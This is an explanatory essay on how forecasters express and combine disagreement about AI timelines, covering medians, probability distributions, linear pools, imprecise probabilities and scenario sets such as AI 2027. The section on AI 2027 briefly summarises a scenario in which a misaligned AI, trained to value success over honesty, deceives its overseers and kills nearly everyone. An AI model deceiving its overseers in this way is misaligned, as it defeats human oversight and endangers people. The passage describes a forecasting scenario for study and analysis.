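# Scenario sets and single forecasts as ways to represent disagreement about AI timelines

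## What do AI forecasters disagree about, and how can it be written down?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers take to mean an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Central estimates from company researchers, academics, economists and professional forecasters for various milestones range from 2027 to the end of the century. Forecasters also disagree about takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and how fast this happens) and about how very capable AI would affect work, economic growth and human safety.

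Some forecasters express their view of AI timelines as a single year. Others give a probability for every year, or describe several possible futures without choosing between them. Each form leaves something out, so a reader may think two forecasters agree when they do not, or disagree when they are talking about different things.

### The basic terms

A possible world is one complete way the future could go. In one possible world, an AI company automates its own research in 2028 and a rival steals the result; in another, the theft fails; in a third, nobody automates AI research this century. An event is anything that happens in some possible worlds and not in others, such as "AGI exists before 2040". Its probability is the total probability of the worlds in which it happens.

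A milestone is the event whose date a forecaster tries to predict, and T is the year it arrives. A probability distribution divides 100% among the possible years and "never". The median is the first year by which the probability of arrival, P(T ≤ t), reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year. The two often differ because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive before today. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) from 2027 to 2028 during work on the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was still his mode, and the authors left the story centred on that year.

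A scenario is a coherent account of one path into the future. It stands for many possible worlds that share its main events but differ in details it leaves out. A scenario set is a group of scenarios of which at most one can come true. In 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about a set of three scenarios, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary of the survey in the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, includes the probability, or weight, that each group gave to each scenario.

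Karger's team also asked how fast the economy would grow under each scenario. The answers are conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of an outcome assuming that a stated scenario happens. The probability of outcome A given scenario B is P(A and B) / P(B), or how often A happens among the worlds where B happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns against reading such answers as claims about causes. Worlds with rapid AI progress may also have heavy investment and calm politics, so growth could be high in them partly for reasons other than AI.

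### Definition, date, path and effects

People who seem to disagree about AGI may just mean different things by it. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and didn't define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could judge a year later whether that prediction was right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions the case made in a *Nature* article that current frontier AI should already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar a bit higher, but he agrees that this is now debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan around it from below, and they argue about whether they are inside it only once the mist begins.

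Forecasters who agree on a definition may still disagree about the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who belong to the AI Futures Project, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considered the same milestone and the same METR estimate. He disagreed only about the date, and by fairly little, putting the chance of arrival in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

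Forecasters can agree on when AI agents will become autonomous developers of AI and still disagree about takeoff, the course of progress after that point. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics, then at AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies were.

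People can also agree on what AI will be able to do and disagree about its effects. Every participant in Karger's survey answered for the same rapid-progress scenario, but according to Klement on Investing, only AI industry insiders expected it to bring economic growth above 4% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, adds that the experts thought the fastest scenarios could reduce labour force participation. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the group's latest survey in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, says that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A low answer is hard to interpret because it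 may come from someone who thinks very capable AI is safe or from someone who doubts that anybody will build it.

### Uncertainty within a person, disagreement between people

Uncertainty is the spread within one person's forecast, and disagreement is the difference between people's forecasts. Both appear in the forecasts that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The three are colleagues who share a forecasting model, and each gave a distribution for the same milestone, the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

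Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030, so their medians differed by at most 26 months. Each forecaster's own uncertainty was larger than that disagreement. Kokotajlo's 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. Halstead's ran to January 2050 and Lifland's to October 2070. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each fall inside the other's range, so each man thought the other's central estimate quite possible.

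The three disagree most about the late part of the distribution. Their 10% points fall within six months of each other, in the first half of 2027, but their 90% points are forty years apart. A reader who saw only the medians would see a mild disagreement about the near future and miss the much larger one about how long the wait could be if the milestone isn't reached soon.

Group medians make it even harder to tell uncertainty from disagreement. A survey median of 2042 could come from a thousand people who are each unsure, or from two confident camps on either side of that year.

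### Current forecasts

The medians below come from very different exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its figures come from the panel's spring round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports the Metaculus median. AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024.

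| Who | Milestone | Median | Date of forecast | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for all authors | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo); January 2029 (Halstead); January 2030 (Lifland) | August 2026 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
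| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Early 2026 | Lower bar than many definitions of AGI |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2026 | None stated |
| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | December 2024 | The 2023 survey assumed that science continues undisrupted |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by FRI's definition | 2047 | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
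| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by FRI's definition | 2050 | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | All occupations automatable | 2098 | December 2024 | The 2023 survey assumed that science continues undisrupted |

The medians in the third column are for different milestones, so they don't form a scale from bold to cautious. A forecaster could hold several of them at once without contradiction. An automated coder could exist inside one company and do nothing but write software. FRI's AGI must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Ord's transformative AI is powerful enough to take over from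 humanity if its goals went wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Sarma and colleagues sort milestones into three stages: a capability first exists, widely used products include it, and society starts to change measurably. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 and one who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The lag between stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

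The AI Impacts surveys are the nearest thing to an experiment on how much definitions affect forecasts, because they ask researchers from one population about two similar milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should arrive with the first or very soon after. In one survey, respondents nevertheless put high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and full automation at 2098, 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and colleagues, reports dates of 2047 and 2116 from the 2023 survey, a gap of 69 years.

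Nobody has fully explained this. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed published timelines, suspects that "automation" makes people think of machines at work in the economy, even though the surveyors told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Two descriptions of nearly the same thing produced medians more than twice as far apart as AI Futures' 2027 and the FRI experts' 2050, so the gap between those two dates is, on its own, weak evidence of how much the two groups disagree about AI.

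Even a shared abbreviation can have different meanings. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they used a much less demanding definition, machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter almost as much as the milestone. FRI first asked its panel for the probability that more than half the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The year 2050 is the median *given* that they do. If a single forecaster held both views, their probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, or 60% overall, so this forecaster's unconditional median is between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures figures need a similar correction because they are conditional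 on no government or group of companies deliberately slowing development. Anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates.

Forecasts can also differ because people answered on different dates. Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030 in August, and in November he expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two rows look out of order, because replacing a company's researchers is a broader job than replacing its programmers. But METR's estimate came out between the two forecasts, and Lifland changed his mind.

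Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Such a system would very probably pass the performance part of FRI's test. The FRI experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Someone who accepted both 50% for the first and 20% for the second would have to give at least a 30% chance to worlds in which this AI exists before 2028 but most of the panel still does not agree, eleven years later, that AGI exists. Secrecy, high running costs, a deliberate halt or a catastrophe could each produce such a world, but 30% is a lot to give them. Part of the gap must be a real difference about how fast AI is improving, or was in the spring, before the panel could have seen METR's estimate.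 Sarma and colleagues judge the field as a whole similarly. They say definitions account for some of the disagreement, but people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still come to very different conclusions.

Forecasts are safest to compare when they share a milestone, a condition and the date they were made. The rows above allow only two such comparisons, one among the three AI Futures authors on the automated coder and one between FRI's experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts are only three years apart.

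### One date, a distribution or a scenario set

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a date. The three AI Futures authors could each use one to state their August view of when an automated coder will arrive, which would give November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

If Kokotajlo and Lifland each drew a probability distribution instead, a listener would see that Lifland gives a 10% chance to dates after October 2070, even though his median is only 26 months later than Kokotajlo's.

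They could instead write a scenario set together. In one scenario, the automated coder arrives before the spring of 2030 and AI research speeds up at once. In another, it arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, after current methods have run into trouble and somebody has found better ones. In the last, companies still employ human programmers in 2050. At most one of these can come true. Each could also describe things that a curve over dates can't show, such as who builds the system and how governments respond. All three authors could endorse the set, since none of their published ranges excludes any of the scenarios. They could then add their weights or leave them off.

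## What does a single date leave out, and do probability distributions restore it?

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord examines a probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo published for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI. The most likely single year is 2028, but only 27% of the probability falls by then, so Kokotajlo thought 2028 would probably pass without the milestone. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

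These figures are out of date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and their November forecasts are earlier still. The curve's shape is what matters here. It climbs steeply to an early peak and then declines over decades, and Ord finds much the same shape in the other forecasts he looks at.

### Why no single year sums it up

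The mode is the only visible feature of Kokotajlo's curve, but it depends on how finely one divides the calendar. The most likely year is in the current US presidential term. But when Ord splits the same distribution by term, the next term is the most likely, at 35%. The current term gets 28%, the one after next gets 13%, and everything later gets 24%.

The median, 2030, doesn't have this problem, but it is an unremarkable point on the curve, and Ord expects almost anyone who hears "4 years" to think of roughly three to five years. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to a wait of less than about a year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands this and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that reply understates the information in the distribution, but he prefers it to "4 years" as a summary.

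People also confuse different kinds of single-year forecast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was centred on Kokotajlo's mode, but for the team as a whole Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the probability lay on slower progress. When the group released a new forecasting model months later, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their mistakes, including the Washington Post's comparison of Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from the mode adds a year to the delay.

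The Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with a different kind of number, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. The inputs were Eli Lifland's, though some of the papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. A date produced this way is not necessarily anyone's median forecast. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of coming within five years. A model with both inputs set to their medians gives five years. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the median wait is longer.

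People who hold the same distribution can also sound as if they disagree. Ord's distribution for transformative AI has an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Someone worried about catastrophe might point to the early part and warn that the world could change within a few years. A more conservative speaker might say that a wait of 10 to 20 years is more likely than one of a few years. Ord accepts both statements, and he suspects that a substantial part of the argument over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution.

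### Should everyone's distribution be broad?

Ord concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. This is a claim about what to believe, though he also draws advice about hedging from it. One argument for it is that many informed people with different training have studied the question for years and still give very different dates. To hold a narrow range, a person would have to think it very unlikely that any of those who disagree sees the matter more clearly. Ord argues that among equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time.

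His other argument is that the experts' own distributions are already broad. He uses a comparison from Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue between Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the funder Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch). Each gave a distribution for the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

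Ord points out that the three distributions overlap a good deal, even though their medians look incompatible. On one chart, they have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord also notes that Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, roughly half Erdil's earlier figure.

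The strongest objection is to Ord's calling the people who disagree "peers". Forecasters also dispute who counts as a peer on this question, and someone who has studied the arguments may have learned something about who reasons well. Kokotajlo told Habryka that in 2020 he had compared about half a dozen ways of forecasting AI, including polls of AI scientists and inferences from the stock market. He decided that models based on computing power were the best and gave the rest little weight. If that judgement was sound, widening his distribution to match the polls would ignore what he had learned. Cotra deferred to others selectively. She named the people whose views had proved better than hers in 2020, including Kokotajlo, and said whose opinion counted most with her.

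Forecasters also influence each other, which makes their spread hard to interpret. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project extrapolated "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the part of this factor above 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the simplest version of the model, he expected the factor to rise from 2 to 20 before an automated coder arrived. The part above 1 would have to double a little over four times, so the longer doubling time delays the automated coder by about six months. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

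The spread also depends on whose views are included. Erdil mentions the economist William Nordhaus, who believes AI may still be more than a century away from surpassing people at almost everything. Including more economists like him would lengthen the tail, while including only company researchers would shorten it. Ord's first argument is therefore a reason to widen a narrow distribution, but it can't establish by how much.

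Forecasters can also have reasons other than deference to widen their distributions. Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and published 60% and 80% instead, mostly because of factors the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's past forecasts are another reason to be cautious about narrow ranges. By the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. A narrow range around 2070 or 2050 would have excluded the median he adopted soon afterwards.

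Experts may also all be wrong in the same direction, in which case the spread of their forecasts understates the uncertainty. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters who had published at least two forecasts for similar definitions of AGI. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved to earlier dates. During 2025 only one did, while several moved later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier. The forecasters were reacting to the same news, and the differences between their forecasts at any moment were little help in predicting how far the whole group was about to shift.

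The objection is right that published opinions aren't all equally informed. But it doesn't justify a narrow range, because the forecasters with the most detailed models still put large probabilities on dates decades apart. New evidence can justify one. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate then led them all to think 2027 was likely.

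### Combining two forecasters

Replacing each person's year with a distribution solves many of these problems for individuals. Reporting a group's view then requires a method for combining the distributions, and the choice of method matters most when their disagreement is greatest.

Suppose forecaster A spreads all the probability of the milestone's arrival evenly between 2028 and 2032, and forecaster B spreads it all evenly between 2045 and 2065. Their medians are 2030 and 2055, which average to 2042.5, a date both forecasters rule out.

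A linear pool averages the probabilities instead. If both forecasters count equally, then for any date t:

P(T ≤ t) = ½ P_A(T ≤ t) + ½ P_B(T ≤ t)

The result has two humps, with half the probability in 2028–2032 (12.5% a year), half in 2045–2065 (2.5% a year), and none in between. This is the "mixture model" Ord has in mind when he writes that one could do a lot worse than to mix the three forecasts from 2023.

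Quantile averaging takes the year by which A thinks arrival is 10% likely and the year by which B does, averages the two, and repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. A reaches probability p at 2028 + 4p and B at 2045 + 20p, so the average is 2036.5 + 12p. The result is a single uniform distribution from 2036.5 to 2048.5. The table compares the results.

| Chance of arrival | A | B | Linear pool | Quantile average |
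|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| By 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 29% |
| By 2050 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Between 2032 and 2045 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The last row is the strongest argument for the linear pool. A and B agree that the milestone won't arrive between 2032 and 2045, yet quantile averaging puts 71% of the probability there. A linear pool never gives an event a probability outside the range its members give, so it keeps any probability they all agree on.

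Quantile averaging is easier to defend when forecasters share a picture of the future and differ over one number in it. If two people extrapolate the same trend with different doubling times, the true doubling time may well lie between theirs, and so would the date. Averaging the dates also keeps a familiar shape, whereas a linear pool of several single-peaked forecasts can have several peaks. A and B aren't in that situation, because they can't both be nearly right and a compromise between them describes a future that neither expects.

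The AI Futures Project uses a linear pool to combine its own methods. Its August 2026 update estimated when an automated coder would arrive from coding uplift, from AI companies' revenue and from time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. Each author chose a weight for each method, and the model combined the results as a weighted mixture. All three methods gave similar dates, so this pool has no gap in the middle. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident, though the authors concede that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs.

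Even a linear pool does not show whether people are unsure or divided, and a survey median has the same limitation. If a third forecaster, C, gives A and B each a 50% chance of being right, C's own distribution is identical to the pool of A and B, including its two humps.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Anyone who still has the individual forecasts can measure the difference. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean is the average date, with each date counted according to its probability. Let F be a forecaster picked at random from the group. The law of total variance is:

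Var(T) = E[Var(T | F)] + Var(E[T | F])

The first term is the average variance within the forecasters' distributions, which measures uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, which measures disagreement.

An even distribution over w years has a variance of w²/12. This is 16/12, or 1.3, for A and 400/12, or 33.3, for B, so the average variance within forecasters is 17.3. Their means, 2030 and 2055, are each 12.5 years from the joint mean of 2042.5, so the variance between forecasters is 12.5², or 156.3. The total variance is the sum of the two, 173.6, and disagreement between the forecasters makes up 90% of it. C alone holds the same combined curve, so disagreement is zero and all 173.6 is uncertainty.

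The quantile average has a variance of 12, which is less than the average of A's and B's own variances. Combining the two forecasts this way therefore makes the group look more certain of the date than B is.

Variance works badly for AI timelines because many people put some probability on "never" or on the very distant future. If the milestone might never arrive, neither the mean date nor the variance exists. Replacing "never" with a remote year doesn't help. Suppose B moves 5% of the probability to the year 3000. B's variance rises from 33 to more than 42,000, and disagreement's share of the total variance drops from 90% to about 6%, even though A and B disagree about this century as much as before. Erdil's one-in-five chance of more than 175 years would similarly dominate a calculation using real forecasts.

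Probabilities by a stated date avoid this, because they can take "never" into account without assigning it a year. If forecaster i gives probability p_i to arrival by 2050, and p̄ is the group's average, the same law becomes:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

For 2050, A assigns a probability of 100% and B assigns 25%. The total variance (the left side) is 0.234, of which 0.141 comes from the difference between A and B, so disagreement accounts for 60%. If B moves 5% of its probability for each date to "never", that share rises to 62%. The share also depends on the date. For 2040, where A assigns 100% and B assigns 0%, disagreement accounts for all of the variance.

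In August, the three AI Futures authors gave different chances that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a little under 90%, Halstead 60% and Lifland 50%, for a linear pool of about two-thirds. By the same method, disagreement accounts for only about an eighth of the total uncertainty, and the rest is uncertainty that each of them already had. A date in the 2050s would show more of their disagreement about the long tail, so a report on a group should include several dates.

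### Leaving the disagreement unaveraged

Some philosophers and statisticians would not average at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a person without good grounds for choosing between several probability functions should suspend judgement among them and treat each as permissible. The person's state of belief is then a set of functions. Peter Walley developed a general statistical theory of such sets in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

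Each event then has a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values in the set. Somebody who keeps both A and B would put arrival by 2050 at 25–100%. Walley interpreted these bounds as betting prices. This person would pay up to 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if the milestone arrives by 2050, and would sell it only for £1. At prices in between, they would do neither. C would both buy and sell at 62.5p. The set therefore distinguishes C from the pair, which the linear pool couldn't do. It also preserves A and B's agreement about 2032–2045, where both bounds are zero.

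Levi also wanted the set to include every mixture of its members. The 50–50 pool would then be one permissible view among many rather than the group's opinion. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the bounds, since a mixture always falls between the functions it mixes.

A drawback is that one extreme forecaster can move a bound. If a hundred people give arrival by 2050 at least a 50% chance and one more gives it 0%, the lower probability is zero, while the linear pool would barely move. For arrival by 2040, A and B produce a range of 0–100%, which accurately records their disagreement but gives the reader no other information about 2040. The set also doesn't record how credible each forecaster is, so it suits a small group whose members all deserve to be taken seriously better than a survey of thousands.

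### What a curve over dates still omits

Even a complete set of distributions leaves out the path to the milestone, and forecasters often disagree about the path.

Erdil's forecast from 2023 shows how much a probability distribution can leave out about the path to AGI. He told Habryka that he saw a 50% chance that, in 30 years, a model based on computing power would turn out to have captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it was importantly wrong, his dates became much later, because he saw no other clear route to AGI. His distribution was thus a linear pool, or weighted average, of his forecasts for two futures. This could produce his median if, for example, AGI had an 80% chance of arriving within 40 years in the first future and a 20% chance in the second, since the equally weighted average is 50%. Another person could reach the same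 median by expecting steady, slow progress and never considering that computing power might stop helping.

Two people can also agree about near-term AI progress and disagree about what it implies for timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Someone with later dates could still predict the same scores but consider them weaker evidence of how close the milestone is. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, but their distributions over dates don't show it.

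Kokotajlo tried to bring out these differences in the 2023 dialogue. He sketched a path in six stages, from a better chatbot in early 2024 to superintelligent AGI in late 2026, and asked how likely each participant would consider "AGI by 2027" after each stage. He said in a later comment on *AI Timelines* that the path was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median.

| Stage of the path | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
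|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: the model becomes a general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: researchers at AI companies become about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
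| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil start with very different probabilities of AGI by 2027, but they respond similarly to most of the events on the path. The events up to mid-2025 multiply the odds (the chance of AGI by 2027 divided by the chance against it) by nine for Kokotajlo, twelve for Cotra and almost seven for Erdil. A later event, AI doing nearly all of a company's AI research, roughly doubles the odds for Kokotajlo and Cotra but multiplies Erdil's by 44.

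Part of that jump comes from wording. Erdil read the stage as AI doing practically all the work of an AI company, which he thought would already be AGI. He said his figure would be lower if the AI could do only the research. Cotra did not think it obvious that a system able to do AI research could do everything else. A question about a year would not have revealed this disagreement about how one ability is connected to others.

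Some of these differences surfaced later in the comments on *AI Timelines*, where Cotra reported that AI had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, which made her timelines substantially shorter. She had also expected a reliable assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping, but none had appeared. How much this matters depends on whether useful assistants should have been expected in 2024 if superintelligence were to arrive by 2027. Cotra thought many people firmly believed they should, Kokotajlo hardly believed it, and she was somewhere in the middle. Only people who held this belief had much reason to move their dates when the assistants didn't appear.

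The date carries some information about the world in which AI arrives. Ord expects that if AI reaches a milestone in 2028, roughly today's companies, technology and American president will still be in place. By 2035, he writes in Forethought, a burst bubble may have removed the present leaders, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may have changed the politics of AI. But transformative AI could arrive in 2035 whether today's leading companies have collapsed or become dominant, and a probability distribution over dates would represent both worlds by the same point.

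## What do scenarios add, and how are sets of them built?

Two forecasters can give the same probabilities for when AI will arrive and for how fast takeoff will be, and still expect different futures. Suppose each gives a 50% chance to arrival before 2035 and a 50% chance to a fast takeoff. The first thinks a fast takeoff would follow an early arrival, because early success would mean that current methods are very powerful. The second thinks it would follow a late arrival, because companies would by then own far more computing power to run the new system on. So the first gives 50% to "early and fast" and 0% to "late and fast", while the second does the opposite.

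They could reveal the difference by giving a probability to every combination of date and speed. This becomes unmanageable once they add questions about companies, governments and safety, since nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. A scenario describes the order and causes of events in one combination, which even a full table of probabilities would leave out.

### The steps of *AI 2027*

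*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The table lists the main steps up to where the story splits in two.

| Step | Why it happens in the story | How a critic could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: coding agents speed up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by half | OpenBrain trained them to help with AI research | Researchers mostly wait for experiments, so faster coding saves little |
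| February 2027: Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's newest model | China has fewer and worse chips, so it struggles to catch up by itself | Chinese companies can stay close without stealing |
| March 2027: an AI that codes better than any human makes algorithms improve four times as fast | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | There is too little computing power to test all the new ideas |
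| September 2027: its successor outperforms human researchers and has goals nobody intended | Training rewards success more reliably than honesty | Training works as intended, or tests catch the problem early |
| October 2027: the danger becomes public, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down | The Chinese project is only months behind | Several American companies share the lead, so one committee can't decide for all of them |

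If the committee keeps racing, the AI deceives its overseers and eventually kills nearly everyone. If the committee slows down, researchers replace the dangerous model with a safer one, and a small group of people ends up in charge of superintelligent AI.

The committee's dilemma shows how timing, takeoff speed and politics depend on each other. A lead of a few months matters only because AI now improves AI, so a small advantage could soon become a huge one. The lead is small partly because of the theft. The choice falls to whichever officials are in office in 2027. If the same technical events happened in 2035, a different government might face five equal competitors, or a Chinese company in the lead.

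Some steps are precise enough for readers to recalculate. In its notes to the scenario, the AI Futures Project attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If only the algorithms improve four times as fast, total progress speeds up by a factor of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1, or 2.5, which the project puts at roughly two. Someone who credits algorithms with only a quarter of past progress would get 1.75, and should expect the later steps to take longer.

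Interviewers have questioned individual steps in the story. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk, asked Kokotajlo how plausible the Chinese theft was. He answered "quite plausible", because the two countries already hack and infiltrate each other constantly and AI is becoming a more valuable target. Someone who disagrees can say whether they doubt China's motive, its ability to steal the model or the effect of the theft on the race, which they could not do if Kokotajlo had given only his median.

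The forecast doesn't depend on other details in the story. The authors specify the type of contract under which the US government works with OpenBrain, but say in a note that they are "not at all confident" about it and chose one to be concrete. A critic could show that the government would use a different contract without undermining the forecast. The main text doesn't separate such details from the steps that the ending depends on, so readers have to work out which is which.

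The newsletter jasmi.news distinguishes critics who dispute the predictions in *AI 2027* from those who object to scenario forecasting as a medium. Some in the second group complain that the story obscures how much people can still change, and that it relies on its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Checking the story step by step doesn't answer this complaint, because a reader can reject any step but can't see how many other paths the authors considered or how close they came to choosing one.

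### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

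A forward method can miss the most likely path even if the authors choose the most likely next step every time. Suppose the first period can go in direction A, with a probability of 60%, or B, with 40%. A has three equally likely continuations, and B has one with a probability of 90%. The authors will choose A and arrive at a path with a probability of 0.6 × ⅓, or 20%, but the most likely path through B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Starting again reduces the problem, because on the second attempt the authors know where their early choices lead.

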